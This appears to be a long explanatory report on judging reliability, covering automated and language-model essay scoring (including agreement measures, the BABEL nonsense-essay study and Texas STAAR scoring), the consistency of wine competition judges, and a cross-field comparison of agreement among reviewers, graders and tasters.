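No program could pass if it were compared with one of the 1961 readers, whose scores correlated at 0.31, but a fairly mediocre program would pass if it were compared with the readers of ASAP's set 4, who agreed at 0.85.

Measuring the gap between human-human and human-program agreement, called degradation, doesn't solve the problem. When Loukina and colleagues compared one simulated program with different groups of readers, its degradation ranged from −0.05 to −0.30, although its scores never changed. A negative figure means that the program agreed with a reader more than two readers agreed with each other. Some nearly perfect programs ranked below medium ones on this measure only because different readers had scored the essays.

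Measurement researchers therefore also estimate how well a program predicts the readers' "true score", the average that an essay would get from an unlimited number of readers. One method divides the program's correlation with a single reader by the square root of the correlation between two readers. Another is the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting true scores / variance of true scores)

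A program that predicts every true score exactly gets 1, and one that gives every essay the average score gets 0. Nobody can observe true scores, but researchers can estimate the size of the readers' errors if two people independently score some of the essays. They then subtract the part of the program's apparent error that comes from the readers.

Casabianca and colleagues warn that nobody has established how high PRMSE should be. They also found that kappa and PRMSE can conflict. One question had a kappa of 0.86, which would easily pass the usual test, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. Some newer work reports both measures, including *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), which evaluates AI graders for schools.

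A "true score" is still only the readers' shared opinion, so a high PRMSE can't show that a program detects anything they all missed, or that it would work on other kinds of essays. Williamson, Xi and Breyer therefore also ask whether the program suits the purpose of the test, whether its scores relate to independent measures, whether it works on different tasks, and how it affects different groups of students.

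### Essays written for the program

Critics have long objected to the measurements programs use. NCTE, an American association of English teachers, complains that some programs judge vocabulary partly by the average length of words, and the development of ideas by the length and number of sentences in each paragraph. A program may also give the right score for different reasons than a reader would. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a study in which e-rater seemed to judge language less severely than human raters did.

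Perelman and three colleagues exploited these weaknesses with a program called BABEL, short for Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator. A user types a keyword such as "privacy" and gets an essay of elaborate nonsense, according to the National Education Policy Center. Scoring programs gave such essays high marks. Perelman returned to the subject in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020).

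A program can agree well with graders and still give nonsense high scores. Students who use long words correctly often write better essays, so word length helps predict scores among students who are trying to write well. That relationship disappears when someone strings long words together to get a higher score. A test on ordinary essays wouldn't reveal the problem, because hardly any of them would be nonsense.

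Defenders can fairly reply that few students hand in nonsense, and that a program could send strange essays to a human reader. But students can take advantage of a program without writing nonsense. If they learn that long essays score well, they may add padding, and the agreement measured earlier would no longer apply.

Language models depend much less on such simple measurements, so BABEL is weak evidence against them. They can still have biases that students could learn to exploit.

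### Language models as graders

The results for language models vary too much for any single figure to be useful. Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Quadratic weighted kappas, recorded for 38 of the studies, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Correlations, recorded for another 22, ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, with many between 0.50 and 0.80. Li and colleagues didn't calculate an overall average, because some studies reported only their best result while others reported dozens of results for different models and instructions.

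The square-root result implies that if a program really correlated at 0.97 with a single reader, two readers would have to correlate with each other at 0.94 or more (0.97 squared). Readers agreed far less than that in every ASAP set. The 0.97 may come from essays that were unusually easy to score, or from a comparison with an average or agreed score instead of one reader's. A correlation of 0.50 would be close to the highest a program could reach with readers like those of 1961, but poor with readers like those in ASAP.

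Most of these studies also used old models. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of them and GPT-3.5 in 22, so the results are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. The choice of essays also limits what the studies show, since 53 used essays in English and only three focused on elementary school children. Many researchers used ASAP, which has been public since 2012, so some of its essays and scores may have been in a language model's training data. Li and Ng (2024), in *Automated Essay Scoring*, argue that the field has focused too much on beating earlier results on a standard dataset.

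One of the worst results comes from university essays. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) reports kappas between −0.04 and 0.02, so the models agreed with the human scores no more than chance would predict.

The same study is one of the few to look at repeatability. The researchers had each model score every essay three times and measured agreement among the three sets of scores with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. The values ranged from 0.00 to 0.42, and most were not statistically significant. The researchers take this as weak agreement, but the lowest values are hard to interpret. Three random rankings would give a W of about 0.33 on average, so random scoring alone can't explain a value near 0. The model might have given almost every essay the same score, leaving almost nothing to rank. That would also help explain why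 it agreed so little with human scores.

A model that gives an answer the same score every time could still be biased. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for bias against certain styles of English. The researchers reworded answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing to sound informal or non-native. Two open models, a version of LLaMA and Qwen 2.5 72B, then graded them. Both kinds of wording led to consistently lower essay scores than human graders had given.

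The models barely penalised informal wording in mathematics, but they gave nearly full marks to most mathematics answers whatever the wording, which left little room for a bias to appear. The small penalty is therefore only weak evidence that the models are fairer when answers are clearly right or wrong. Their mathematics scores had almost no correlation with the human scores, and across all three subjects the correlations were only 0.32 and 0.34.

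The fairness of lower marks for informal essays depends partly on the scoring guide. Graders can reasonably penalise slang in an exam in formal English. It is harder to defend marking down the quality of an argument just because the writer's English sounds foreign, and an overall correlation could easily fail to reveal this if it affected only a small share of students.

More recent research hasn't produced a general answer. The title of an October 2026 paper describes the problem well: *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model, prompt and institution*. A university that wants to use a language model needs to test that model, with its own instructions, on its own students' work. Researchers have also begun to use essays from national exams. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus,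 Allkivi and colleagues (2026) compared language models with older statistical methods. They published their code and predicted scores but weren't free to share the essays, so outsiders can't regrade them with a newer model.

### Automated scoring in Texas

Texas already uses automated scoring for its state school tests, called STAAR. Developers train the scoring program, which isn't a general-purpose chatbot, on human scores for each question, using measures of writing quality and features related to meaning.

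In spring 2024 the program scored 9.69 million answers to reading and writing questions, including 3.2 million essays. Human readers also scored about 28% of the answers, and for those the human score counted. Only the program scored the other 72% or so, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024).

The system sends about one in ten answers to a human reader at random, to check how well the program is working. It also sends answers with unusual vocabulary or scores, and those on which the program is least confident. The readers don't see the program's score. During the testing period, the developers retrain the program on some of the randomly chosen answers and rescore everything with the new version.

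Some answers automatically get a zero, including essays of eight words or fewer and those mostly copied from the question or reading passage. In the third grade, 9.6% of essays were too short and 5.4% were mostly copied.

The agency used the thresholds from Williamson, Xi and Breyer and limited how far the program's exact agreement with a reader could fall below that between two readers. It found that every question met these criteria in the random sample. This is much better evidence than a comparison on the answers sent to readers because of low confidence, since the random sample represents ordinary students' work. But the criteria still depend on how well the readers agree. Two readers score every essay that goes to humans, so the agency could also estimate how well the program predicts their shared opinion.

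Teachers and schools have been less satisfied. Texas AFT's *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, published by a teachers' union, reports a jump in zeros on a high-school English exam. About eight in ten written answers got zero in the autumn, after automated scoring began, compared with roughly a quarter in the spring, when people scored them all. State officials replied that many students who take the autumn exam have already failed it once. The new scoring and the different mix of students could each explain the jump, and the two percentages can't separate their effects. Having people score a random sample of the autumn answers would show whether the program gave more zeros than they do.

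Dallas schools asked for new scores on thousands of tests, and about a third went up, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. At one high school, 22 of 59 scores rose, and seven students who had failed their English exam passed it. The changes had serious consequences for the students, but they don't prove that the program that first scored the tests was less accurate than a person. Suppose two human scorings give the same total for 40% of essays, and the second is equally likely to be higher or lower for the rest. Then 30% of scores would go up without any computer involved. Schools also have good reason to request rescoring for tests whose scores look too low. To find out how much the program contributed to the increases, Texas would need to rescore a similar group of tests that people had scored the first time.

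## Can wine judges repeat their own scores, and do they agree with each other?

Wine judges repeat their own scores better than chance, but few consistently give the same wine the same medal. Judges on one panel agree with each other at least as well as reviewers of a conference paper. When two competitions judge the same wine, their verdicts hardly agree.

Repeatability is easier to measure in wine judging than in peer review or essay grading. Judges can be given the same wine twice under different numbers, and after tasting a dozen others in between, they may not recognise it. A peer reviewer would notice getting the same paper twice, and most essay graders would notice a repeated essay.

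### One bottle, three glasses

Robert Hodgson, who had taught oceanography and statistics, owned a small winery in northern California. He decided to study wine competitions after his wines won at some and got nothing at others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. From 2005 to 2008 he tested the judges at the California State Fair's large commercial wine competition, and reported the results in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008).

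Each panel of four judges got a flight of about 30 wines. Some of the wines were secretly served three times, always from the same bottle, so a bad cork couldn't explain a difference between the three scores. The judges scored every glass on their own before discussing it, and Hodgson used only these first scores so that no judge could look consistent by listening to a colleague.

Judges gave three glasses of the same wine identical scores about 18% of the time, mostly for wines they rejected. Some later papers describe the 18% as the share that got the same medal, which is a looser standard because each medal covers several scores. Only about 10% of judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal category. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold.

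The conference committees also agreed more on what to reject than on what to accept. For wine, the scale may partly explain this. Scores ran from 80 to 100, which left little room to separate a dull wine from an undrinkable one, so three low scores were likely to match.

Across all judges, repeated scores of the same wine had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so two scores would differ by about four points on average, and by ten or more about one time in twenty. How bad this is depends on how widely the judges spread their scores. If one judge's scores across a flight had a standard deviation of 5 points, repeatability would be 1 − 3.6²/5², or 0.48.

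Hodgson also used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between wines and between judges with the variation in repeated scores. In 30 of the 65 panels, the wine was the only factor with a statistically significant effect. In the other 35, either differences between judges also had a significant effect or the wine had no significant effect. Judges may have differed in some of the 30 panels too, since a test on so few glasses can easily miss a real difference.

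Judges who were consistent one year didn't seem more likely to be consistent the next. Among the 26 judges Hodgson could compare across years, the correlation between one year's consistency and the next was −0.01. Perhaps all the judges were about equally inconsistent, and the best performers in any year were lucky. With only 26 judges, though, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.38. A few triplicates also give a poor measure of any one judge's consistency, which would make a real difference in skill hard to detect.

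### A larger test in Australia

The Australian Wine Research Institute runs a course for people who assess wine professionally. Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, collected scores from 571 participants over 15 years. Three-quarters were winemakers, and the rest were traders, researchers and journalists. They knew the course would evaluate their judging, but not which wines in the large flights were duplicates.

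The participants rated overall quality on a 20-point scale and could weigh the wine's qualities as they liked. The correlation between their first and second scores averaged 0.45 for reds and 0.35 for whites. It was statistically significant for two-thirds of the participants with reds, but for only half with whites. A modest correlation often fails a significance test when a taster has scored only a few wines twice, so the other half may still have scored whites with some consistency.

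Gawel and Godden also measured how far apart a taster's two scores for the same wine were and how often they fell in the same quality category. These results look better than the correlations. Most tasters were consistent in points, and agreement on categories was moderate to very high. Most tasters also gave different wines clearly different scores, so their consistency wasn't just a result of using a narrow range of scores.

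The two studies conflict less than their tone suggests. Three scores are less likely than two to all fall in the same category. A taster can also put wines in the same broad categories twice but rank the wines within each category differently, which would give high category agreement and a low correlation.

Gawel and Godden suspect that tasters repeated their scores better for reds because they could see the colour, which stays much the same between glasses of the same wine. Relying on any stable cue makes scores more repeatable, even a useless cue like the weight of the bottle. Earlier research had found that deeper colour tends to go with flavour and other qualities people like, so colour is a useful cue, but part of the advantage for reds may still come from looking rather than tasting.

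### Should judges have to pass a test?

Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, proposed defining an expert as a judge whose own repeated scores have a weighted kappa of at least 0.7. Fewer than 30% of judges in either his study or the Australian one would have qualified.

Kappa suits this purpose because judges can look consistent by avoiding extreme verdicts. Pucilowski, the State Fair's chief judge when Hodgson tested its panels, complains in *Observations on Wine Judging* (2019) about judges who never throw out a wine or give a gold. Judges who give only bronzes and silvers are always close to the other judges' scores and can easily move up or down to match them. A judge who tossed a coin between bronze and silver would repeat their own earlier verdict half the time and otherwise be only one medal away, but would have a kappa of 0.

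A judge who passes a consistency test may not be consistent a year later. If consistency doesn't carry over, a competition that hired only the top 30% would mostly be hiring judges who happened to score consistently when tested. Hodgson's sample of 26 judges is too small to settle whether it does, so a competition would need to test the same judges repeatedly to find out.

Training judges might help more than selecting them. Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, told the Los Angeles Times that competition judges don't have enough training in sensory perception to give repeatable evaluations. This is somewhat uncertain, though, because most of the Australian tasters were winemakers and their scores were still only moderately repeatable.

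Judges can fail a strict consistency test and still do better than random scoring. *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (Bodington, 2017) examined four tastings with hidden repeats, including data from the State Fair. About a third of judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two-thirds within two ranks. As a rough comparison, someone ranking ten wines at random would put two glasses of the same wine next to each other 20% of the time, and within two places of each other 38% of the time.

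Those results depend on the other wines in the tasting. Almost anyone will place the repeated wine's two glasses together if it is the only sweet one, but even a careful judge will have trouble if all the wines are similar.

Occasion noise in wine may also include real changes in what the judge is tasting. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, notes that the taste of earlier wines, a tired palate, exposure to air and changes in temperature can all make one glass seem different from another. A medal still should not depend on these factors, because customers will drink the wine under other conditions.

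### The Paris tasting

In *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, Ashton (2012) requires experts to both repeat their own scores and agree with other judges, because a judge could be perfectly repeatable and still disagree with every colleague. The most famous comparison of wines by judges is the blind tasting that the British wine merchant Steven Spurrier organised in Paris in 1976. Nine French judges scored Californian and French wines out of 20, and the top white and the top red were both Californian.

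The judges agreed to some extent about the ten whites. Kendall's W for their rankings was 0.43, which for nine judges means an average correlation of about 0.36 between two judges' rankings. If the two organisers' scores are included, 21 of the 55 pairs of tasters had correlations above 0.5, and only four had negative ones.

The judges agreed too little to settle which wine won. Chateau Montelena, from California, had the highest total, but its scores were among the most scattered. The judges agreed most about Meursault Charmes, the French wine that came second. A statistical model based on each judge's ranking of the wines, instead of on total points, puts the Meursault first.

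The judges tasted the wines one after another, and Bodington confirmed with Spurrier that nobody had ever disclosed the order. The order may have affected the results, since early experiments found that the first wine in a sequence has an advantage, and a 2009 study found that knowledgeable tasters were more likely than novices to favour the first and last wines.

### Thirteen competitions

Wineries enter the same wine in several competitions, so comparing the results gives a much larger but less controlled test. In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, Hodgson (2009) compared the 2003 results for more than 4,000 wines, using entries and awards that a newsletter for wine enthusiasts had collected.

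Of these wines, 2,440 had entered more than three competitions. About 1,140 of them, or 47%, won at least one gold. But about 960 of the gold winners, or 84%, got no award from at least one other competition.

The 84% sounds worse than it is, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances to do badly. Suppose a wine enters five competitions, each of which gives a gold to the top 15% of entries and nothing to the bottom 40%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of gold winners that also get nothing somewhere depends on how well the competitions agree:

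| Correlation between two competitions' scores | Gold winners that also get no award somewhere |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 0.11 | 82% |
| 0.50 | 47% |

Even competitions that agreed moderately well would therefore produce many such pairs of results. The medal rates in the example are invented, but the actual figures are clearly nearer the top of the table than the bottom. Hodgson told the Los Angeles Times that, among wines that entered exactly five competitions and won a gold, about 75% got no award from at least one of the others.

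The average correlation between competitions was 0.11. This is better evidence than the 84%, because it doesn't depend on how many competitions a wine enters. It also doesn't fit well with Hodgson's conclusion that winning a gold at one competition is statistically independent of winning one at another.

With a correlation of 0.11 and the medal rates above, winning gold at one competition would raise a wine's chance of gold at the next from 15% to about 19%. If golds were strictly independent, the chance would stay at 15%. The advantage is very small, but the correlation is an average over 13 competitions and thousands of wines, so it is unlikely to be positive by luck.

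Both findings could be roughly right if the competitions mainly agree about bad wines. Judges at the State Fair were most consistent when they rejected a wine, and a shared dislike of faulty wines would produce a small correlation even if the choice among decent ones were nearly random. If so, gold medals depend mostly, but not entirely, on chance.

### When competitions use different rules

Robert Small, who chaired the Los Angeles County Fair's competition, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "hogwash" to put everything down to chance. Joe Roberts, a wine blogger, argued in the same article that competitions differ in how well organisers run them and how skilled their judges are. Golds from a good competition could therefore be meaningful and still look random when mixed with results from poor ones.

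Standards now differ between competitions. *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) lists the rules of five large international ones. The data below show the share of entries that win a medal at each competition, the lowest score that earns a gold, and the result for a wine with 88 points.

| Competition | Entries that win a medal | Lowest score for a gold | Medal for 88 points |
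|---|---|---|---|
| Decanter World Wine Awards | 82% | 95 | Bronze |
| International Wine Challenge | 71% | 95 | Bronze |
| International Wine & Spirit Competition | 83% | 90 | Silver |
| Mundus Vini | 30% | 90 | Silver |
| Concours Mondial de Bruxelles | 30% | 88 | Gold |

Judges at all five competitions taste the wines without seeing the labels, but Decanter tells its judges the price range. Three of the five let senior judges or panel discussions adjust the scores. Mundus Vini and the Brussels competition follow the rules of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV), an intergovernmental body. Under those rules, judges score ten separate qualities, and the wine's score is the average of the judges' totals, leaving out any total more than seven points from the average. The president of a jury can send a wine to another jury, whose scores replace the first ones. No more than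 30% of entries can win medals, so if too many qualify, the lowest-scoring of those get none.

Different thresholds can easily explain why a wine wins gold at one competition and silver at another, or bronze at one and nothing at another. They can explain a gold at one and nothing at another only if the first competition's gold is easier to win than the second's lowest medal. At these five competitions, a score high enough for gold at one would earn at least a bronze at all the others, unless the 30% limit removed it. The American competitions of 2003 had their own rules, but the same reasoning applies to them.

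Differences in strictness alone also can't explain a correlation of 0.11. If two competitions ranked the wines identically but one was harsher, wines with higher awards in one would still tend to get higher awards in the other. Converting scores to medals would lose some information, but not nearly enough to reduce a strong correlation to 0.11.

Roberts's objection is harder to dismiss, because the average covers 78 pairs of competitions and some pairs could agree quite well. A competition could answer it by sending a sample of its entries to two separate panels, as NeurIPS did with papers. Comparing results between competitions also can't rule out differences in the wine, and Hodgson acknowledged that wineries might be sending different samples to different competitions.

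### Judges at the same table

Correlations between the State Fair's own judges are much higher than 0.11. Bodington calculated them for pairs of judges who scored the same wines there in 2019, and most were between 0.3 and 0.7. If individual judges correlate at 0.3, the average scores of two four-judge panels should correlate at 0.63. If they correlate at 0.5, the panel averages should correlate at 0.80. The correlations between panels at different competitions are far lower than either figure.

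These correlations are also surprisingly high. Judges normally agree with each other no more closely than they agree with themselves, and the Australian tasters' own repeated scores correlated at only 0.45 even for reds. The many wines that the State Fair's judges score over the competition may differ more in quality than those in the Australian flights did, which would raise the correlations. The State Fair's judges may also have been better tasters.

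Another explanation is that judges on one panel share some of their occasion noise. Bodington reports that judges feel tempted to overrate a dry, acidic wine that follows several sweeter and more alcoholic ones, because it is refreshing. If everyone on the panel tastes in that order, they may all raise their scores and seem to agree about the wine's quality. When the same wine is served again after different wines, all the scores may drop. The order of the wines would then both raise agreement and lower repeatability.

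Temperature and exposure to air work in the same way. Judges who taste from one bottle at about the same time get much the same wine, but the wine may be different at another competition. The form that State Fair judges use also lists each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol level and sugar content, so a shared prejudice against sweet wines, for example, would count as agreement. Discussion could also increase agreement if judges change their scores after hearing each other, as the NIH's grant reviewers did.

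No one knows how much each of these influences contributes. But agreement between judges on the same State Fair panel is a poor guide to whether a different panel would give the wine the same medal.

Averages also hide a few judges whose ratings seem unrelated to the rest of the panel's. Bodington (2021), in *Rate the Raters*, studied 54 judges who scored 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. He calculated the correlation between each judge's ratings and the combination of the other judges' ratings that best predicted them. Most correlations were strong and positive, but about 10% of judges gave ratings indistinguishable from random ones.

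A shortage of data doesn't fully explain this result. With three to five judges on a panel, each would have scored roughly 150 to 250 wines, enough to detect even a weak relationship with the others' scores. But "random" here means only that the other judges' scores don't predict this judge's, which would also be true of a judge with unusual but perfectly stable tastes. Before dropping the judge, a competition should test for consistency by serving some wines more than once without telling the judge.

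### The luck of the jury

Within a single competition, a wine's medal can also depend on which jury tastes it. De Nicolò and Dubois analysed scores from the 2022 Citadelles du Vin in France, which follows the OIV rules. Nine juries judged 124 dry white wines, and 18 juries judged 340 dry reds. Each jury had five members and tasted its own set of wines.

Juries' average scores ranged from 83.9 to 88.6 for whites and from 81.4 to 91.0 for reds. De Nicolò and Dubois attribute the differences to the random assignment of wines and the varying number that each jury tasted, but these don't seem to explain differences this large. If the juries had been equally harsh and had drawn their wines at random, the standard deviation of their averages should have been about 0.8 points for reds and 0.9 for whites. It was 2.6 for reds and 1.5 for whites. Some juries were probably harsher than others, unless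 the way the organisers grouped the wines gave some juries better ones.

De Nicolò and Dubois propose to standardise the scores. Their method adjusts each judge's scores to have the same average and spread, then averages them within the jury and converts the result back to the competition's overall scale. With medals for about the top quarter of wines, this change alone would have replaced eight of the 31 white winners and roughly a third of the 77 red winners. (The counts for reds don't quite add up, but either 25 or 28 would have lost their medals.)

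Standardising scores is fair only if every jury gets equally good wines. If one jury happened to taste an excellent group, standardising would lower its high scores to match the common average, and some of those wines would lose medals they deserved. An uneven split is quite likely among the whites, because each jury tasted only 12 to 15 of them. Standardising is probably still worthwhile for the reds because it corrects for harsh juries, and the gaps between the juries' scores for reds were much larger than chance would produce.

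Medal thresholds are another problem, because they can separate a wine scoring 89 from one scoring 90 even when the judges can't tell the two apart. In the Citadelles data, two wines judged by the same jury had to differ by about two points on average (1.4 to 2.7, depending on the jury) for the difference to be statistically significant. Other competitions may need a larger gap. If five judges were as inconsistent as those at the State Fair, their average scores for two wines would have to differ by about 4.5 points.

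De Nicolò and Dubois therefore divide the scale into classes as wide as the smallest significant difference, and treat all the wines in one class as equal. Tenths of a point then make no difference within a class, but they can still separate two wines near a boundary. With classes 2.06 points wide, the average width for reds, a wine with 90.6 points falls into one class and a wine with 90.7 into the next.

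Judges may not use the points to make fine distinctions between wines. Bodington reports that across 8,400 ratings made under the OIV system, scores clustered just below the thresholds for bronze, silver and gold. Some judges seem to decide which medal a wine should miss and then choose a number to match.

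## How do the three fields compare on one scale?

When judges work to their own standards, the three fields look about equally reliable. Two reviewers of a paper, two readers of an essay or two tasters of a wine typically give scores with a correlation between 0.3 and 0.45. Essay readers who share training and a scoring guide agree much more closely.

It is easy to mistakenly compare the reliability of one judge with the reliability of a panel's average. *The preferences and prejudices of Australian wine critics* gives both for four critics who scored the same 258 wines. The intraclass correlation was 0.43 for a single critic and 0.75 for the average of all four. The ASAP essay readers had a kappa of about 0.75, but that was between two individual readers, so it should be compared with the single critic's 0.43. Wine critics therefore agree less well than trained essay readers.

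Recent peer-review figures show the same increase. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.33 for one reviewer and 0.66 for the average of about four, based on 8,655 submissions to ICLR 2025.

The table keeps the two kinds of figure apart. Figures with an asterisk follow arithmetically from the other column.

| Judges | Correlation between two single judges | Chance that two judges put a random pair in the same order | Reliability of a panel's average (judges per panel) |
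|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 reviewers | 0.31* | 60% | 0.575 (3) |
| ICLR 2025 reviewers | 0.33 | 61% | 0.66 (4) |
| Journal reviewers, 48 studies | 0.34 | 61% | 0.51* (2) |
| Norwegian grant reviewers | 0.18 to 0.29 | 56% to 59% | 0.50 to 0.65 (varies) |
| NIH grant reviewers | 0.08* | 53% | 0.2 (3) |
| Essay readers without a guide, 1961 | 0.31 | 60% | 0.47* (2) |
| Essay readers with a guide, ASAP | 0.75 | 77% | 0.86* (2) |
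| Wine judges, Ashton's average | 0.34 | 61% | 0.67* (4) |
| Australian wine critics | 0.43 | 64% | 0.75 (4) |
| Judges at different US wine competitions | 0.03* | 51% | 0.11 (4, assumed) |

The 0.11 in the last row measures agreement between the verdicts of whole panels, so the right comparison is with the 0.575 for NeurIPS committees, not the 0.31 for single reviewers. Two individual judges from different competitions would agree even less.

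### From a correlation to a choice between two items

A correlation of 0.34 is hard to picture. It is easier to imagine taking two items at random, asking two judges which is better, and counting how often they pick the same one. Preference learning collects judgments in this form too. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived the conversion for scores that follow a bell curve:

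chance of the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

Here *r* is the correlation between the two judges, and arcsin(*r*) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is *r*.

The correlation between two judges, *r*, can be drawn as an angle. Each judge is an arrow from the centre of a circle, and the cosine of the angle between the two arrows is *r*. A random pair of items is a third arrow, equally likely to point in any direction. A judge prefers the first item if the third arrow is within 90 degrees of the judge's own, and the second item otherwise. When *r* is 0, the judges' arrows are at right angles and they make the same choice half the time. When *r* is 0.50, the arrows are 60 degrees apart, so the judges disagree for 60 of every 180 degrees, or a third of the time, and agree 67% of the time. A correlation of 0.34 gives 61% agreement, and 0.80 gives 80%.

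61% is not much better than the 50% that tossing a coin would give. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, repeats an example of Dunlap's that uses data the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1896, in which the heights of fathers and sons correlated at 0.40. At that correlation, if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. One reviewer's ranking of two papers predicts another reviewer's ranking slightly less reliably than the fathers' heights predict which son is taller.

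The same formula gives the chance that two judges put a single item on the same side of the average. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.34 and each accepts the half of the papers they scored higher, they would make the same decision on 61% of papers, but their kappa would be only 0.22. This gap between kappa and the correlation probably helps explain why Bornmann and colleagues found an average of 0.17 in studies that reported kappa and 0.34 in studies that reported an intraclass correlation. It is also why the table leaves out kappas for accept-or-reject decisions.

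The formula assumes that both judges' scores follow bell curves and that each judge is equally noisy about every item. The second assumption fails for wine, since Bodington cites several studies in which a judge's ratings varied more for some wines than for others. The formula also doesn't allow for ties, though judges often give two items the same score or medal. If different people score the two items, as in most peer review, the correlation has to count differences in harshness as disagreement.

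The result is an average over easy and hard pairs. For judges who correlate at 0.34, the chance of agreement is only 50% if the two items have the same shared quality. It rises to about 74% if the gap between the items is large, at two standard deviations of shared quality.

### What the gap between repeatability and agreement means

Ashton's 2012 review compared wine judges with experts in several professions. Repeatability, or how well judges agreed with themselves, ranged from 0.91 in meteorology to 0.70 in clinical psychology, compared with 0.50 in wine. Agreement between judges ranged from 0.75 to 0.37, compared with 0.34 in wine. Judges agreed with themselves more than with each other in every field, as the score model predicts.

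With judges' offsets left out, the gap between repeatability and agreement is individual taste, and whatever repeatability falls short of 1 is occasion noise.

| | Shared quality | Individual taste | Occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profession at the top of both ranges | 75% | 16% | 9% |
| A profession at the bottom of both ranges | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Wine judging | 34% | 16% | 50% |

By this calculation, differences in taste, a common explanation for disagreement about wine, account for only about a sixth of the variation in a wine judge's scores, while occasion noise accounts for half. Members of a profession at the bottom of both ranges would agree with each other about as poorly as wine judges do, but more of their disagreement would come from stable differences of opinion.

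Dividing agreement by repeatability estimates how closely two judges' opinions would match if each judge were perfectly consistent. The result is 0.68 for wine and 0.53 for the bottom of the professional ranges. Experienced wine judges also seem to share more of their stable opinions than people judging voices do. Personal taste accounts for about a third of the stable variation for wine, compared with 59% to 75% for singing and speech.

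These subtractions are rough, because they combine averages from different studies. They also understate the effect of taste, because some of the judges' agreement comes from the order of the wines. The comparison puts wine judges at a disadvantage, since a second glass may be warmer than the first, while a forecaster who looks at the same charts twice gets identical information.

For peer review and essay grading, the gap between how well judges agree with themselves and how well they agree with each other is mostly unknown, because so few people have scored the same item twice without noticing. If two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.3 and reviewers were as repeatable as clinical psychologists, 40% of the variation would be taste and 30% would be occasion noise. If they were only as repeatable as wine judges, taste would account for 20% and occasion noise for 50%. In the first case, an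 editor who wanted a fuller picture would benefit from finding reviewers with different views. In the second, much of the apparent difference in views would disappear if the same people read the paper again.

### Is it easier to agree on what is bad?

Judges often seem more consistent about what they reject than what they accept. In 2021, NeurIPS committees repeated 49% of each other's acceptances and 85% of each other's rejections. At the California State Fair, most of the wines that got three identical scores from a judge had been rejected by that judge, though this shows how consistent individual judges were, not whether they agreed with each other. The essay figures combine good and bad essays, so they can't show whether graders follow the same pattern.

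Cicchetti's review *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1991, reprinted 1993) found that when one journal reviewer favoured a manuscript, the other agreed 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% when the first reviewer was against it.

The psychologist Gerald Wasserman, in a commentary printed with Cicchetti's review, thought this was a seductive excuse for doing nothing, since funders can never pay for all the good research and might settle for a system that reliably keeps out the bad. He took Cicchetti's figures for 150 grant proposals, of which each reviewer liked 52. The second reviewer agreed with 54% of the first one's favourable verdicts and 76% of the unfavourable ones, a gap of 22 percentage points. Wasserman then imagined two reviewers who, instead of reading the proposals, drew balls from a bucket with 52 white and 98 black ones. They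 would agree on 35% of the favourable verdicts and 65% of the unfavourable ones, so chance alone would produce a gap of 30 points, larger than the real one. Reading the proposals added ten agreements of each kind to the number expected by chance.

Marilyn Demorest, another commentator, proved that when there are only two possible verdicts, agreement corrected for chance is always the same for acceptance and rejection, because every disagreement involves one of each. At NeurIPS, the 49% and the 85% both give a kappa of 0.345 when corrected for chance, so the contrast between them reflects how few papers the conference accepts.

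If low acceptance rates cause the pattern, it should reverse at journals that accept most submissions. At a major chemistry journal that accepts more than 70% of its manuscripts, reviewers did agree significantly more on acceptance than on rejection, according to *Peer review* (2011).

Cicchetti conceded the point for two verdicts but replied that a real difference could still appear with more than two. At a medical journal with six possible recommendations, agreement corrected for chance was 0.44 for outright rejection and between 0.27 and 0.33 for the three kinds of acceptance. But Demorest had already calculated the same measure for American Psychologist, which had five categories, and found 0.52 for outright rejection and 0.51 for unconditional acceptance. Different results at two journals are not much evidence that reviewers generally agree more on rejection than on acceptance.

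Bounded scales can also produce agreement at the extremes. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, studied ratings of audio and video quality, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. If an item's average rating is 1, everyone must have given it a 1, because nobody can go lower to balance out a 2. The variance of the ratings therefore has to shrink to zero at both ends of the scale. *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison* (2022) describes a common assumption about how it shrinks, which on a five-point scale works out as:

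variance = *a* × (average − 1) × (5 − average)

The constant *a* measures how much people disagree in the experiment as a whole. An item with an average of 1.5 would have less than half the variance of an item with an average of 3, and so would an item with an average of 4.5. A bounded scale therefore favours agreement on bad items over good ones only when judges use the bottom of the scale more freely than the top, which may well have happened at the State Fair.

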